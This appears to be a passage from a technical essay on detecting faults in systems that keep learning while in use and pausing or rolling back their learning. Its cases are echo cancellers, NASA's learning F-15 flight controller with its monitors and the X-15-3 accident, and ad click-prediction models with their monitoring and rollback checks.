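- The far-end signal, the near-end voice and the background noise are independent Gaussian noise, with constant powers that the canceller knows.
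- The main filter has correctly learned the old path.
- If the path has changed, the shadow filter has already learned the new one.

Under these assumptions, the test reduces to multiplying the current output of the echo path by a weighted mix of that output and the two filters' predictions. If near-end speech would be much louder than everything else, the test measures only the power of the output. If it would be very faint, the test checks whether the output follows the loudspeaker signal as the difference between the new and old paths predicts. Between these extremes, the formula combines the two measurements in the best way.

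A single sample is still poor evidence, because the product fluctuates widely under either explanation and the waveform of even a loud voice can be passing through zero when it is measured. Even without background noise, a setting that detected nearly every case of one event also mistook the other event for it fairly often. As near-end speech grew louder from very faint, the test at first became less accurate, because the speech obscured the echo without yet dominating it.

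Averaging solves most of this. An average over 100 independent samples would fluctuate one-tenth as much as a single sample, but neighbouring echo samples are dependent because they come from nearly the same stretch of loudspeaker signal. Bershad and Tourneret therefore ran 10,000 simulations instead of deriving the error rates. With about 100 samples, the test detected an event with a probability of 0.99 and a false-alarm probability of 0.01, except when an echo path with a gain of 6 dB had its delay shifted by a single sample. That case needed a longer average.

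At 8,000 samples a second, a detection delay of 100 samples lasts only 12.5 milliseconds. But a canceller that made a decision every 12.5 milliseconds would make 80 a second, and a 1% error rate would produce nearly one mistake a second. Bershad and Tourneret's canceller therefore also requires a run of earlier readings to agree before it accepts a new path. This safeguard is improvised, unlike the sequential alarms used with some image classifiers, which limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole time they operate.

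The results on a real voice were mixed. Bershad and Tourneret took a conventional canceller, replaced only its decision logic, and tested both versions on a Swedish recording of about 114,000 samples. The new version responded to the first path change within 400 samples, compared with 4,800 for the conventional one. After the second change, which also shifted the delay by about 300 samples, the conventional version was faster, although a separate delay estimator caused much of the difference. Neither version reacted to the long stretch of double-talk between the two changes. Bershad and Tourneret expect any practical version to do worse than their theoretical curves, because a canceller has to estimate the powers that the theory assumes are known.

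### A freeze that prolongs itself

A false alarm usually does an echo canceller little harm, because freezing weights that are already right leaves them right. Mohammad (2007), in *Simple and efficient solutions to the problems associated with acoustic echo cancellation*, accepts false alarms about 10% of the time in order to miss only about 0.1% of double-talk. A false alarm does more harm just after the echo path has changed, because the canceller then freezes weights that are wrong.

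With some detectors, such a freeze keeps itself going. Mohammad's double-talk detector computes

1 − (average of e × d) / (average of d²)

which is close to 1 when the filter cancels the whole microphone signal and lower when something remains. A value below a threshold, say 0.9, trips the freeze. Now suppose that nobody at the near end is speaking, but the echo suddenly doubles in amplitude. The filter predicts half of it, so the error is half the microphone signal and the detector reads 0.5. The canceller freezes. Because it is frozen, the filter goes on predicting half of the echo, and the detector goes on reading 0.5. When the hold time runs out, nothing has changed and the freeze continues. The far end hears the echo until the path happens to return to its old state or something else intervenes.

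The same formula gives 2 if the echo halves, so a weaker echo lets learning continue. The lock-up occurs only when a change leaves unpredicted sound at the microphone. The Geigel rule avoids this lock-up because it doesn't use the filter's error, but a new echo path that returns more than half the amplitude will still trigger it repeatedly while the far end is talking.

In the example, a few seconds of further learning would have removed the fault. The breaker made the decline permanent because it monitored a signal that only learning could improve. Any breaker that blocks updates until performance recovers carries the same risk.

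Mohammad's remedy is a second detector that can override the first. It computes the size of

(average of e × d − average of e²) / (average of d² − average of e × d)

Near-end speech adds the same power to all three averages, so it drops out of both subtractions. The result is near zero when the filter matches the path. In the doubled-echo example it is 0.5, and learning restarts regardless of the double-talk detector's output. In simulations, the override detected a switch to a different measured room response and changes in echo strength of 2 and 6 dB.

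Mohammad claims that the override detects any change in the path, but the formula can miss a new reflection that appears at a different delay while the old echo stays the same. For a noise-like signal, the new reflection is unrelated to the old echo, so the average of e × d equals the average of e² and the override reads zero. If the new reflection is as strong as the old echo, the double-talk detector reads 0.5, so the canceller still locks up. With real speech, the two echoes would be partly related, and the override might respond, but more weakly.

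### Two filters in parallel

A canceller can avoid the lock-up by never freezing the filter that learns. It uses two filters, an arrangement Bershad and Tourneret trace to a 1977 paper by Ochiai, Araseki and Ogihara. The background filter, which is the shadow filter described above, updates all or nearly all the time. The foreground filter cancels the echo but does not adapt on its own. When the background filter proves better, the canceller copies its weights to the foreground filter. During double-talk the background weights may become badly wrong, but the far end never hears the result.

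The foreground filter is a frozen copy in the sense used for the spam filter, and the copying rule is a gate. If the gate wrongly blocks a copy, the harm is limited, because the background filter keeps learning, its advantage grows, and the gate checks it again a moment later.

The difficulty moves into the copying rule. Comparing the two errors is enough after a path change, provided the canceller can wait, but it works badly during double-talk. If the near-end voice has a power of 1 and the leftover echoes of the two filters have powers of 0.001 and 0.01, the total errors are 1.001 and 1.01. A tenfold difference in echo has become a difference of less than 1%. Mohammad lists the conditions that such cancellers typically combine:

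- Both the loudspeaker signal and the microphone signal are strong enough to learn from.
- The background error is smaller than the foreground error by a set factor.
- The background filter removes a minimum share of the microphone signal, which it can't do while an unrelated voice is present.
- A double-talk detector finds no near-end speech.

If all these conditions hold for, say, three frames (short blocks of samples) in a row, the canceller copies the weights. Mohammad added a further test that applies the path-change formula to each filter and allows copying only if the background filter has scored better for about five frames. On a standard set of telephone tests, this lowered the echo left during double-talk from −46.4 to −57.7 dBm0 (a measure of signal level). The requirement was −40 dBm0, so the canceller had already passed without the new test.

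The idea also works in rooms, where echo paths are longer. Haneda, Makino and colleagues report in *Implementation and Evaluation of an Acoustic Echo Canceller using Duo-Filter Control System* that a canceller with one adaptive and one fixed filter converged on speech in under 1.5 seconds. The second filter requires extra memory and computation, which Mohammad gives as a reason to prefer a good pair of detectors.

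### A step size instead of a switch

Valin drops the yes-or-no decision and varies the step size continuously. In the white-noise analysis, the value of μ that reduces the weight error fastest is approximately

μ = power of the leftover echo / power of the error

If the near end is silent and the path has just changed, nearly all of the error is leftover echo and μ is close to 1. If the filter is well adjusted and somebody at the near end starts speaking, the leftover echo may be only 1% of the error, and μ immediately drops to 0.01. When the speaker stops, μ rises again without a hold time.

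The error's power is easy to measure, but the leftover echo's is not, because that echo is mixed with everything else the microphone picks up. Valin estimates it as a fraction of the predicted echo. The canceller finds this fraction by measuring, across many frequencies, how closely the output's power rises and falls with that of the predicted echo. Near-end speech varies independently of the predicted echo, so the two hardly match and the fraction stays small. After a path change, the output is mostly echo and follows the prediction closely, so the fraction rises quickly. The canceller still has to distinguish double-talk from a new path, but a small error in the estimate now makes the step size slightly wrong instead of stopping adaptation completely.

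However, if the estimate exceeds twice the true leftover echo during double-talk, learning makes the filter worse. The method would also lock up at the start of a call, when all weights are zero. The predicted echo is then zero, which makes the step size zero, so the weights would stay at zero. Valin therefore fixes μ at 0.25 for a short time at the start.

Valin compared this method with two double-talk detectors in a 32-second test whose echo path changed halfway through. The variable step size recovered faster than either detector and almost as fast as a canceller that never stopped learning. Across different amounts of near-end speech, it removed on average over 4 dB more echo than either detector, even though Valin had given both detectors the best thresholds for the case. The canceller without protection failed to converge when the near-end voice was 10 dB or more above the echo. All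 the echo paths came from one small office, so the figures may not hold in other rooms.

Tashev suggests a similar use for the probability of double-talk. Speech occupies only some frequencies at any moment, so a canceller could slow its learning at those frequencies and keep learning normally at the others.

### What current cancellers do

Current designs combine these methods. WebRTC, the open-source software that browsers use for calls, has an echo canceller called AEC3 with two adaptive filters, named "refined" and "coarse". The developers previously called the coarse filter the "shadow" filter, according to WebRTC's change log for *AEC3*. The code tracks whether it last chose the refined filter's output. Firefox's copy of the code, indexed by Searchfox, also refers to a neural network for estimating leftover echo.

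Ma, Wang and Su (2026), in *Learning Temporal Stabilization for Double-Talk-Robust Delay Estimation in Acoustic Echo Cancellation*, study an earlier step. Before a short filter can learn anything, the canceller has to align the loudspeaker and microphone signals, and near-end speech can produce a false match at the wrong delay. The true match persists while false ones come and go, but height and sharpness do not distinguish them. Ma and colleagues trained a small network of 13,200 parameters to use this difference in duration. When the delay jumped often, the network's average error was 3.9 milliseconds, compared with 20.5 for their reconstruction of AEC3's delay estimator, which could not settle between jumps. In a simulated canceller, the share of frames with less than 3 dB of echo reduction fell from 70.1% to 52.9%. Knowing the exact delay would have reduced it only to 46.2%. They did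 not run the actual WebRTC program.

Other designs let a network control the learning. *A Lightweight Hybrid Framework for Acoustic Echo Cancellation and Suppression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a network of 253,000 parameters to set the step size for each frame, along with a factor that can shrink the old weights, and then to filter out leftover echo. On simulated calls, plain NLMS raised a standard measure of signal quality from 1.00 to 1.35 dB. A smaller network that controlled only the learning reached 2.57 dB, and the full system reached 13.92 dB. Most of the improvement came from filtering out leftover echo rather than from better decisions about when to learn.

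Zhang and colleagues also added a fallback. Subtracting an echo should not make the signal louder than what the microphone picked up, so whenever the filter's output exceeds the microphone signal at some frequency, the system uses the microphone signal there instead. They introduced this limit because training was unstable without it, and they kept it for live use. During a call, the network's parameters stay fixed and only the echo filter keeps learning.

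A network trained entirely in advance would need no freeze, because it doesn't adapt during a call. Zhang and colleagues are unsure how well such networks handle rooms unlike those in their training data. Double-talk remains hard for neural systems too. *Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Acoustic Echo Control* (2026) evaluates echo control with one person speaking and with both, and focuses on double-talk as the challenging condition.

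## Flight controllers that learn in the air

A flight controller must keep flying the aircraft after it stops learning, so freezing it at the wrong moment can do more harm than freezing an echo canceller, which lets a caller hear an echo. NASA worked on this problem in the 2000s in its Intelligent Flight Control System program, using a heavily modified F-15 fighter, tail number 837. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues note in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that a few pilots have landed severely damaged aircraft through great skill and luck. The program's engineers hoped that a controller that learned in flight would reduce the need for such skill and luck.

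At first, engineers only let the system observe. Williams's *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* describes flights in 2003 in which the system estimated how the aircraft responded to its controls, but the computers recorded its estimates without using them. The controller's built-in model contained a known mistake because engineers had trained it for square engine nozzles and the aircraft now had round ones. The system revised one of the model's values by more than 50%. Simulations suggested that the revised values would have improved the aircraft's handling in pitch (nose up or down).

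### Learned corrections and a stability proof

In 2006, the engineers let a neural network influence the aircraft. The controller converted the pilot's stick movements into desired rates of rotation and used a simplified model of the aircraft to calculate how the control surfaces should move to produce them. Conventional feedback corrected the remaining error. The network added a further correction, a weighted sum of inputs such as pilot commands and sensor readings. To test the network, the engineers had the flight computers simulate damage, for instance by holding the left stabilator (half of the horizontal tail) in a fixed position.

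The learning rule updated the weights 80 times a second. Like the echo canceller's rule, it changed each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by that weight's input. A second term pulled each weight back toward zero, in proportion to the weight and to the size of the error. The rule also ignored small errors within ranges called dead zones. Engineers set the limits of these zones at 120% of the errors they saw when they simulated a healthy aircraft making fairly aggressive maneuvers.

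*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, reports a mathematical proof that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded. The weights stay bounded because the second term of the learning rule pulls them toward zero. If an input never exceeds 1 and this pull has a strength of 0.5, any weight above 2 must shrink, however large the error is.

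A bounded error can still be too large. An aircraft that rocks from side to side by the same amount forever has a bounded error, but no pilot would accept it. A proof about the learning rule also doesn't cover a faulty computer that sends arbitrary commands.

### Limits on the learned command

The network's commands came from a single research computer, while the aircraft's flight control system had four redundant channels. The worst failure the engineers considered was therefore a hardover, in which a fault quickly drives a control surface to an extreme position and holds it there. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) describe the protections against it in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*.

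In addition to fixed limits on the weights, the system had a monitor that disengaged the network if the aircraft left an approved range of conditions, for example by flying outside 15,000 to 35,000 feet or accelerating too hard. In a simulated pitch hardover, the monitor tripped at 6 g, too late to keep the aircraft's momentum from carrying it to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, it never tripped, because the sideways acceleration stayed below the limit.

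The engineers then added a "floating limiter", which watched the network's commands instead of the aircraft's response. It worked as follows:

- The limiter placed a window around the current command. Within the window, the command could change as fast as the control surfaces could move.
- The window followed the command, but only slowly. A command that kept moving quickly in one direction hit the edge, and the limiter held it there.
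- At that moment, the limiter also told the network to stop learning and started a timer.
- If the command stayed at the edge for 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the limiter disengaged the network.
- Fixed outer limits caught commands that crept too far without ever moving fast.

With the floating limiter, the simulated pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g. The command was a better signal than the acceleration because it changed before the aircraft responded.

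The limiter also had to let through the large corrections that a damaged aircraft needs. Larson and colleagues gave it a narrow window when the network was first engaged, different settings for the three seconds after a simulated failure, and a third set once the aircraft had stabilized. They chose many of these values according to the type and size of the failure, which they knew because the flight computers created it. On an aircraft with real damage, nobody would know in advance which settings to use.

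In some simulations, mostly of severe failures, the limiter disengaged the network within a few hundredths of a second after it was engaged. These simulations used preprogrammed stick movements. The early disengagements stopped when the engineers instead used recorded stick movements from a human pilot, who compensated for the aircraft's reduced stability.

In an earlier design study, *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations* (2004), Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues accepted slower detection in exchange for a monitor that was easier to validate. They considered 36 signals based on tracking errors and the network's activity. In simulations, any of these could be the first to reveal a problem, but the team kept only six. Tighter settings could restore the lost speed but would cause more false alarms.

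### The switch to the conventional controller

After a disengagement, the aircraft returned to its conventional control laws, which ran on the four-channel flight computers. The monitors could trigger this change automatically, and the pilot could trigger it manually in three ways. Bomben and colleagues explain that the control room also had to clear every experimental setting before the crew selected it. Engineers on the ground could watch the network's weights during the flight.

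Suddenly removing a learned correction can jolt the aircraft. The pilots required that a disengagement change the acceleration by no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways from steady flight. Larson and colleagues met this requirement by restricting what the network could command before disengagement and tuning the limiter in a simulator.

Bomben and colleagues also checked the loads on the airframe by simulating a hardover at every half second of each test maneuver. They flew conditions with loads above 80% of the design limit only if further analysis cleared them. They had first hoped to calculate these loads on board and use them as another monitor, but the flight computer had too little memory. They later concluded that the loads model would have been too inaccurate for this anyway.

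### When learning made the handling worse

The main test was to hold a tight formation with another aircraft while the left stabilator was stuck. Pilots rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). A rating of 3 or better counts as satisfactory. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report these ratings for fine tracking:

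| Stabilator position | Pilot A, no learning | Pilot A, learning | Pilot B, no learning | Pilot B, learning (pitch / roll) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, no failure | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| Stuck at its steady-flight position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
| Stuck 2 degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| Stuck 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

When the controller was not learning, the failure was less troublesome than the engineers had expected. Pilot A's rating improved from 5 to 3 on the second attempt, apparently because the pilot had learned to fly the damaged aircraft. When the controller was learning, the pilots generally found the pitch response better. But in two of the three failure cases, Pilot B got into a roll oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response sustained each other.

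Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the unusual roll response mainly to one weight, which fed roll information into the pitch commands. In their model of the aircraft, increasing another weight restored a normal response with no apparent drawback. The network never made this change because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even while the aircraft was oscillating. The dead zone was meant to prevent unnecessary learning, but here it preserved a fault that learning had introduced. The echo canceller's self-prolonging freeze had a similar effect, although it began with a large error instead of a small one.

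Burken and colleagues found a second problem, a self-reinforcing decline. One of the network's inputs was the output of the conventional feedback, which the controller calculated from the same error that drove learning. The input and the error therefore usually had the same sign, so the corresponding weight tended to grow in one direction. The network's commands also took 50 to 62.5 milliseconds to reach the flight computers. This delay caused errors that increased the weight, and the larger weight made the aircraft oscillate. The oscillation produced more error, which made the weight grow faster, and it could continue even after the pilot stopped moving the stick.

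The redesigned network no longer used that input. It had smaller dead zones, learned more slowly during aggressive maneuvers and let unused weights decay. In a test where the pilot banked from one side to the other, the largest roll-rate error was about 7 degrees per second, compared with 14 without learning and at least 14 with the first network.

For a stabilator stuck at its steady-flight position, Burken and colleagues give average formation ratings of 4 without learning, 5 with the first network and 3 with the redesigned one. They caution that a definitive rating would need more data. The first two averages match the table above if they include Pilot A's initial attempt. Excluding that attempt lowers the average without learning to 3.5 and cuts the redesigned network's advantage to half a point. The smaller roll errors are better evidence that the redesign worked.

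### The loss of the X-15-3

Adaptive flight control had already been involved in a fatal accident. The X-15-3 was the only X-15 rocket plane with an adaptive control system. On 15 November 1967, it went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*. The accelerations incapacitated its pilot, Major Michael Adams, who died in the accident.

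This system, the MH-96, adjusted its own gains, which determine how strongly the controls respond to an error. Control surfaces have little effect in thin air, so the gains must be high there. In denser air, the same gains make the aircraft overcorrect. The MH-96 raised its gains until a small oscillation appeared and then held them near that point.

The accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument and possible vertigo. An electrical disturbance had also degraded the control system and added to the pilot's workload. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin. The adaptive system contributed mainly after Adams recovered from the spin, when it began a sustained oscillation that kept it from lowering its gains as the air became denser. The pitching grew more violent until the aircraft broke up.

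Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) reexamined the accident using modern control theory in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*. In an earlier paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, they had reproduced the aircraft's behavior in a simulation with a detailed model of the MH-96. They consider the MH-96's lack of guaranteed stability a serious weakness and propose a controller with that guarantee. A better controller might well have prevented the final oscillation, but it could not have stopped the pilot from misreading an instrument. A controller with a stability proof can also still oscillate with a pilot at the controls, as the first F-15 network did.

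### What a damaged aircraft falls back to

The safety of a halt depends on the state in which it leaves the aircraft. In Napolitano and colleagues' design, switching back to conventional control also ended the simulated failure, so the fallback controller took over an undamaged aircraft. Real damage would remain after the switch, and the aircraft would lose the correction that the network had learned for that damage.

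How much this matters depends on the damage. With a stuck stabilator, both pilots could fly the aircraft with learning off, so the fallback would probably have been acceptable. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes a more dangerous failure, in which the flight computers moved the aircraft's canards, small movable surfaces ahead of the wing, in a way that reduced stability. At the mildest setting he measured, the controller's response could have weakened by about 46% before the aircraft became unstable, compared with about 7% at the most severe setting.

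Learning increased this safety margin. A breaker that switched to the conventional controller would have removed the improvement when the aircraft had little margin. A badly damaged aircraft may have no safe default, whereas a health app can usually return to a fixed schedule of messages.

The flights could not fully test this danger because NASA flew each canard setting without learning before engaging the network. This sensible precaution showed that the fallback was flyable, but it also meant that the program never tested damage that a pilot could survive only with the learned correction.

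A freeze would keep the correction, but it would also keep any fault in the weights, such as the one behind Pilot B's oscillation. It is also hard to choose when to freeze. In the canard tests, the weights kept changing as long as the pilot kept maneuvering. A rollback to weights saved shortly after the damage might work better if the damage had not spread. Neither a freeze nor a rollback would help if the research computer had failed and was sending false commands. The network would then have to be cut off, even if the conventional controller flies the damaged aircraft badly.

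The floating limiter already stopped the learning before it removed the network. A system for real emergencies could stay in that first stage longer, as long as the computer was working properly, and let the pilot decide when to remove the network.

### Certifying a controller that keeps changing

In slides from 2009, Burken and colleagues asked how anyone could certify a neural network and left the question open. One approach since then has been run-time assurance, which certifies the parts around the network. A monitor supervises the unproven controller and switches to a trusted one while recovery is still possible. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the switch and the trusted controller, but not everything the network might learn. The F-15 had the same basic arrangement. The weakness of this arrangement is that engineers use a model of the aircraft to decide when recovery is still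 possible, and damage can make that model wrong.

Regulators have started with systems that no longer learn. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" systems, whose training has ended, from "learning" systems, which continue to change in use. European guidance from the same year covers only models whose training ended before approval. An authority can examine a fixed model once, but a single examination would not have been enough for the F-15's network because it kept changing in flight.

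## Advertising and recommendation models trained on live data

Aviation regulators have started with models that no longer learn, but advertising companies have let models learn from live data for more than a decade. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes one that Google used for search ads. Showing the wrong ad does far less harm than losing an aircraft, but such a model can make billions of predictions a day, and a fault in its data can distort most of them before an engineer reads the alert.

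### How a click model learns

An impression is one display of an ad to one person. Before an auction for ad space, the model estimates the probability that a person would click on each candidate ad. The auction combines these estimates with the advertisers' bids to determine which ads appear, in what order and at what price.

Google's model gave a weight to each feature, such as a word in the ad or the user's country. It added up the weights of the features present and converted the sum into a probability, p. The person then clicked (y = 1) or didn't (y = 0), and the basic learning rule adjusted the weight of every feature present:

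new wᵢ = wᵢ − ηᵢ · (p − y)

Here ηᵢ is the step size for feature i. If p is 0.02 and nobody clicks, the error is 0.02 and the weights go down slightly. If somebody clicks, the error is −0.98 and the weights go up 49 times as far. The two movements balance when there are 49 impressions without a click for every click, a click rate of 2%.

In McMahan and colleagues' system, the step size for each feature shrinks as the feature accumulates data. By their formula, at a click rate of 2%, the weight of a feature with 100 past impressions changes about 59 times as much per example as the weight of one with a million. The model therefore learns faster about the newer of two ads with the same traffic, whether the data is true or false.

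### How live data can mislead it

A server can record a click when it happens, but the system has to wait for some period before counting an impression as a non-click. Twitter's advertising team found in early 2021 that most clicks on ads came within five minutes, though some came hours later. A short wait gives the model fresher examples but mislabels late clicks as non-clicks. If a fifth of all clicks arrive after the wait ends, a model will learn a click rate of 1.6% when the true rate is 2%.

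Engineers can correct for a constant shortfall, but a sudden delay is more dangerous. If a blockage in the logging system delays every click beyond the waiting period, the model receives every impression as a non-click, and its estimates fall toward zero.

Bots can push click-rate estimates up or down. Suppose an ad has had 1,000 clicks in 50,000 impressions, and bots then view it 10,000 times and click 5,000 times. Its recorded click rate jumps from 2% to 10%, and the ad starts to win auctions it should lose. Bots that load pages without clicking lower the recorded rate.

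An overestimate tends to correct itself once the bots leave, because the ad keeps appearing and people don't click on it. An underestimate can last much longer, since an ad that loses every auction gets no impressions to learn from, which puts the loop gain near 1. ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* describes a service that scores 100 videos and presents only ten. The other 90 get no clicks, however good they are. McMahan and colleagues note that an ad system must sometimes show ads about which it has little data, to learn about them.

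### Scoring each example before training on it

The monitor that needs the least extra computation reuses predictions the model already makes. The model must make a prediction for each impression before learning from it, so engineers can save that prediction and compare it with the outcome before the update. McMahan and colleagues call this progressive validation. Each example is used for testing before training, so the test always uses the newest data. Their system aggregated the results hourly and also broke them down by country, search topic and page layout.

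The raw error is a poor signal for a breaker because it depends on how hard the clicks are to predict, which changes during the day. Suppose the click rate is 3% in one country and 1% in another. When the first country supplies 80% of the traffic, the overall rate is 2.6%. Twelve hours later, when it supplies 20%, the rate is 1.4%, although nobody's behavior has changed. McMahan and colleagues therefore always compared a model with a baseline model on the same data and looked at the percentage difference.

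Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, recommend a second check, on prediction bias. In a working system, the average prediction should roughly match the average outcome. If a model predicts a 2% click rate on average and people click 1% of the time, either the world has changed or something is broken. They call the check surprisingly useful but warn that a worthless model can pass it. For example, if half the ads have a click rate of 1% and half have 3%, a model that predicts 2% for every ad has no prediction bias.

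Checking separate slices of the traffic makes faults easier to find. If a faulty app update halves the recorded clicks from a tenth of the traffic, the overall click rate falls by only 5%, but the rate for that app falls by 50%. Checking slices separately also produces more false alarms. A team that checks 500 slices every hour makes 12,000 comparisons a day, so a test that raises a false alarm once in a thousand comparisons will raise about 12 a day.

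### A logging fault that halves the clicks

Both checks can fail when clicks are recorded incorrectly. In a simplified example, a click model has a single weight, a fixed step size of 0.001 and a million impressions an hour. People click 2% of the time, and the model predicts this correctly. Then a logging fault starts to lose every second click.

| Measure | Before the fault | As the fault begins | After the model adapts |
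|---|---|---|---|
| True click rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Recorded click rate | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Average prediction | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Predicted clicks ÷ recorded clicks | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Log loss on recorded data | 0.098 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Recorded clicks ÷ billed clicks | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Log loss, a common measure of error, grows when a model gives a low probability to what happened. It falls by 40% as soon as the fault begins, because rare events are easier to predict on average, and falls a little further as the model learns the false rate. A breaker set to trip when the loss rises would never do so during this fault.

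The prediction-bias check responds only briefly, because the prediction drops to about 1.7% in one minute and 1.1% in ten. Hourly averages would hide most of the bias. Each update changes the weight by the step size times the error, so the errors must add up to the total change in the weight divided by the step size, which here is 0.70 / 0.001, or about 700 clicks. In the first hour, the model would predict roughly 10,700 clicks against 10,000 recorded, a bias of only 7%. A model that learned more slowly would show a larger discrepancy.

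Comparing the live model with a frozen copy on the faulty records gives a misleading result. The copy still correctly predicts 2%, but its loss on those records is 0.059, compared with 0.056 for the live model, so an operator who trusted the comparison would keep the corrupted model.

Freezing the live model may also not be enough. Many ad systems have a calibration layer, a small correction that brings predictions into line with recorded click rates. McMahan and colleagues describe one form that multiplies a power of the prediction by a learned factor. If this layer kept learning during the freeze, it could learn to halve every prediction. McMahan and colleagues add that, because of the system's feedback loop, theoretical guarantees about the effects of calibration are impossible without strong further assumptions.

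A count of clicks that doesn't pass through the faulty log can expose the fault. Google can charge for search ads only when users click on them (Underwood, 2021, *SRE for ML*), so an advertising company has a financial reason to count clicks carefully. In one minute of the example, the billing system would count about 333 clicks and the training log would record about 167. If people really had begun to click half as often, both counts would have fallen, and the model should have gone on learning. This comparison works only if billing has its own record, because two systems that read the same log will produce the same wrong number. The usual ratio between the two counts may also differ from 1, for instance because the company doesn't bill for clicks that it attributes to bots.

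What the breaker should do depends on how soon it trips. If it trips after one minute, freezing the model keeps its prediction at 1.7%, which may be tolerable. If it trips after twenty minutes, freezing keeps the prediction at almost exactly 1%, so the operator also needs to roll the model back. As with the poisoned spam filter, someone has to fix the data before learning resumes.

In this simplified model, repairing the log and letting learning continue would also work, since the prediction would return to 1.9% within about ten minutes. In a real system, the prediction could stay too low. Suppose an advertiser bids $1 per click and the site shows only ads worth at least $15 per thousand impressions. At a click rate of 2% the ad is worth $20, but at a predicted rate of 1% its estimated value is $10. The site stops showing the ad, so the model gets no new impressions to correct the estimate.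 Sculley and colleagues warn that a fixed threshold like this may become invalid whenever the model updates.

### Limits on actions, and who responds to them

Sculley and colleagues also recommend action limits, which restrict what a system may do regardless of its predictions. An ad system might limit how much it bids in an hour or how large a share of impressions one ad can take. When the system reaches a limit, it alerts a person to intervene or investigate. In the bot example, a limit on impressions would restrict how often the inflated ad appeared, even if every click looked real.

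The limits have to be broad enough that ordinary busy days don't trigger them, so they catch only large errors. The operator would also need a lower limit on ads shown, because an upper limit would miss the logging fault, which makes ads disappear.

An alert to a person may come too late. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. They think it is often worth building systems that respond without human intervention. In practice, the response seems to depend more on people. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), an interview study, reports that engineers kept deployed models working through on-call rotations and manual rules, with less automation than the researchers had expected.

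Companies also have to decide whom to call, which Underwood describes as an unsolved question at Google. A model's developers understand what it is supposed to do, but once the model is stable, its problems often come from stalled pipelines or a lack of computing resources, which reliability engineers are responsible for.

### Outages in one Google pipeline

*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examines outages in one of Google's largest and oldest continuously running machine learning pipelines, drawing on almost 15 years of experience. Of 96 outages, 60 had causes not directly related to machine learning. Many had to do with the pipeline being a distributed system, in which many computers coordinate their work.

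McGlohon (2021), in *Demystifying ML in Production*, summarizes the same review as 30% "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems". These figures don't match the count exactly, since 60 of 96 leaves 37.5% for machine learning. Papasian and Underwood judged separately whether each outage's cause lay in machine learning and whether it lay in the distributed system, so the two shares need not add up to 100%. Common causes McGlohon lists include badly tested software releases, overloaded servers and unexpected interactions between systems.

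The review suggests that a fall in prediction quality at such a company is more likely to come from an ordinary software fault than from the learning algorithm. Halting learning can still protect the model from bad data while engineers repair the fault. But the counts include only failures that somebody noticed and investigated, so a slow distortion learned from skewed clicks may never have been reported as an outage. Underwood (2021) writes in *ML Outage Fable* that model quality is so hard to monitor that many incidents are "detected first in public".

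Some outages freeze a model by accident. If the pipeline stalls, no new versions reach users, and the old one gradually becomes outdated. Unread data also pile up, as they do during a deliberate halt, and McGlohon advises engineers to provide spare capacity to clear the backlog. After a six-hour halt, a pipeline that can process data at one and a half times the normal rate needs another twelve hours to catch up, and the model learns from old data until then.

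### Automatic checks at Meta

Meta (2024) describes a more automated arrangement for its advertising models. The main gate, Snapshot Validator, tests every new snapshot (a saved version of a model) on data held out from training to determine whether it may serve users. Other systems monitor the training data for shifts in the labels and automatically keep models from learning from the affected examples, which is close to a circuit breaker on learning itself. Meta also monitors the input features and disables abnormal ones, and has alerts and automatic countermeasures for the calibration layer.

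According to Meta, Snapshot Validator reduced corrupted snapshots by 74% in two years and covered more than 90% of its ad ranking models, without slowing their updates. Meta doesn't give the absolute number of corrupted snapshots, so readers can't tell how common they were at the start or how many remain. It also doesn't give the thresholds, the false-alarm rate or the conditions under which learning resumes after a block. McMahan and colleagues and Sculley and colleagues describe their monitors without reporting how often an alarm was right. These accounts describe the checks that large companies run but provide little evidence of how well those checks work.

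In the logging example, whether a gate catches the corrupted snapshot depends on the held-out data. If that data came through the faulty log, the snapshot would pass. On data from before the fault, its log loss would be 0.102 instead of 0.098, about 4% worse, and a strict gate could reject it. But if people had actually begun to click half as often, the same gate would reject a snapshot that had correctly learned the new rate.

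Small losses of prediction quality are even harder to detect. Meta notes that engineers struggle to distinguish them from normal changes in traffic, although many small losses can add up to a large one. If each of 20 successive updates makes a model 0.5% worse, a gate that compares each snapshot only with the previous one and allows a loss of 1% will pass them all, and the model will end up about 10% worse.

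### Waiting for a second bad reading

False alarms also add up at large companies because they run so many models. Meta says Instagram's recommendations use more than 1,000 machine learning models. If each had one false alarm every 100 days, engineers would get more than ten a day.

A persistence rule reduces false alarms by requiring a bad signal to last. AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring* gives an example for SageMaker, Amazon's service for running machine learning models. While an operator moves traffic from an old version to a new one, an alarm monitors the average rate of failed requests over the two most recent ten-minute periods. If the alarm trips, SageMaker returns all traffic to the old version.

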